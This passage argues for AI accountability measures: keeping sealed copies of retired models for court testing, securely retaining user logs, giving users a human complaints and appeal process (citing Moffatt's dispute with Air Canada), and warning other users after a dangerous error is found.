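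The company should also keep a working copy of each retired version. An investigator could then repeat the conversation many times, leaving out a symptom or a hopeful remark, to see whether the model gives the same answer consistently or gave it by chance. Winters asks the court to have GPT-4o destroyed, which would prevent such tests in other people's cases. A better order would withdraw the model from public use and preserve a sealed copy for the courts.

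Keeping health and legal conversations for years creates privacy risks, so staff should have to record a reason before opening one. Companies should keep the conversations at least until the deadline for users to sue has passed. Users should be able to download their own logs, including the version details, so that they don't have to rely on the company's copy or, as Moffatt did, on a screenshot.

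Users also need a person to complain to. Before Moffatt brought his claim, an Air Canada representative admitted that the chatbot's words were misleading and said the airline would update the chatbot, but the airline still refused the refund. In an adequate complaints process, a human reviewer with the relevant expertise would read the log, explain the error and offer compensation, and users could appeal to someone outside the company. The chatbot should not write the explanation, because its account of its own reasons may be wrong.

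When the reviewer finds a dangerous error, the company should search for other users who received the same advice and warn them, as a hospital recalls patients after discovering that their test was faulty. An AI company with good logs could do this within hours, and might reach some users before they act on the advice.
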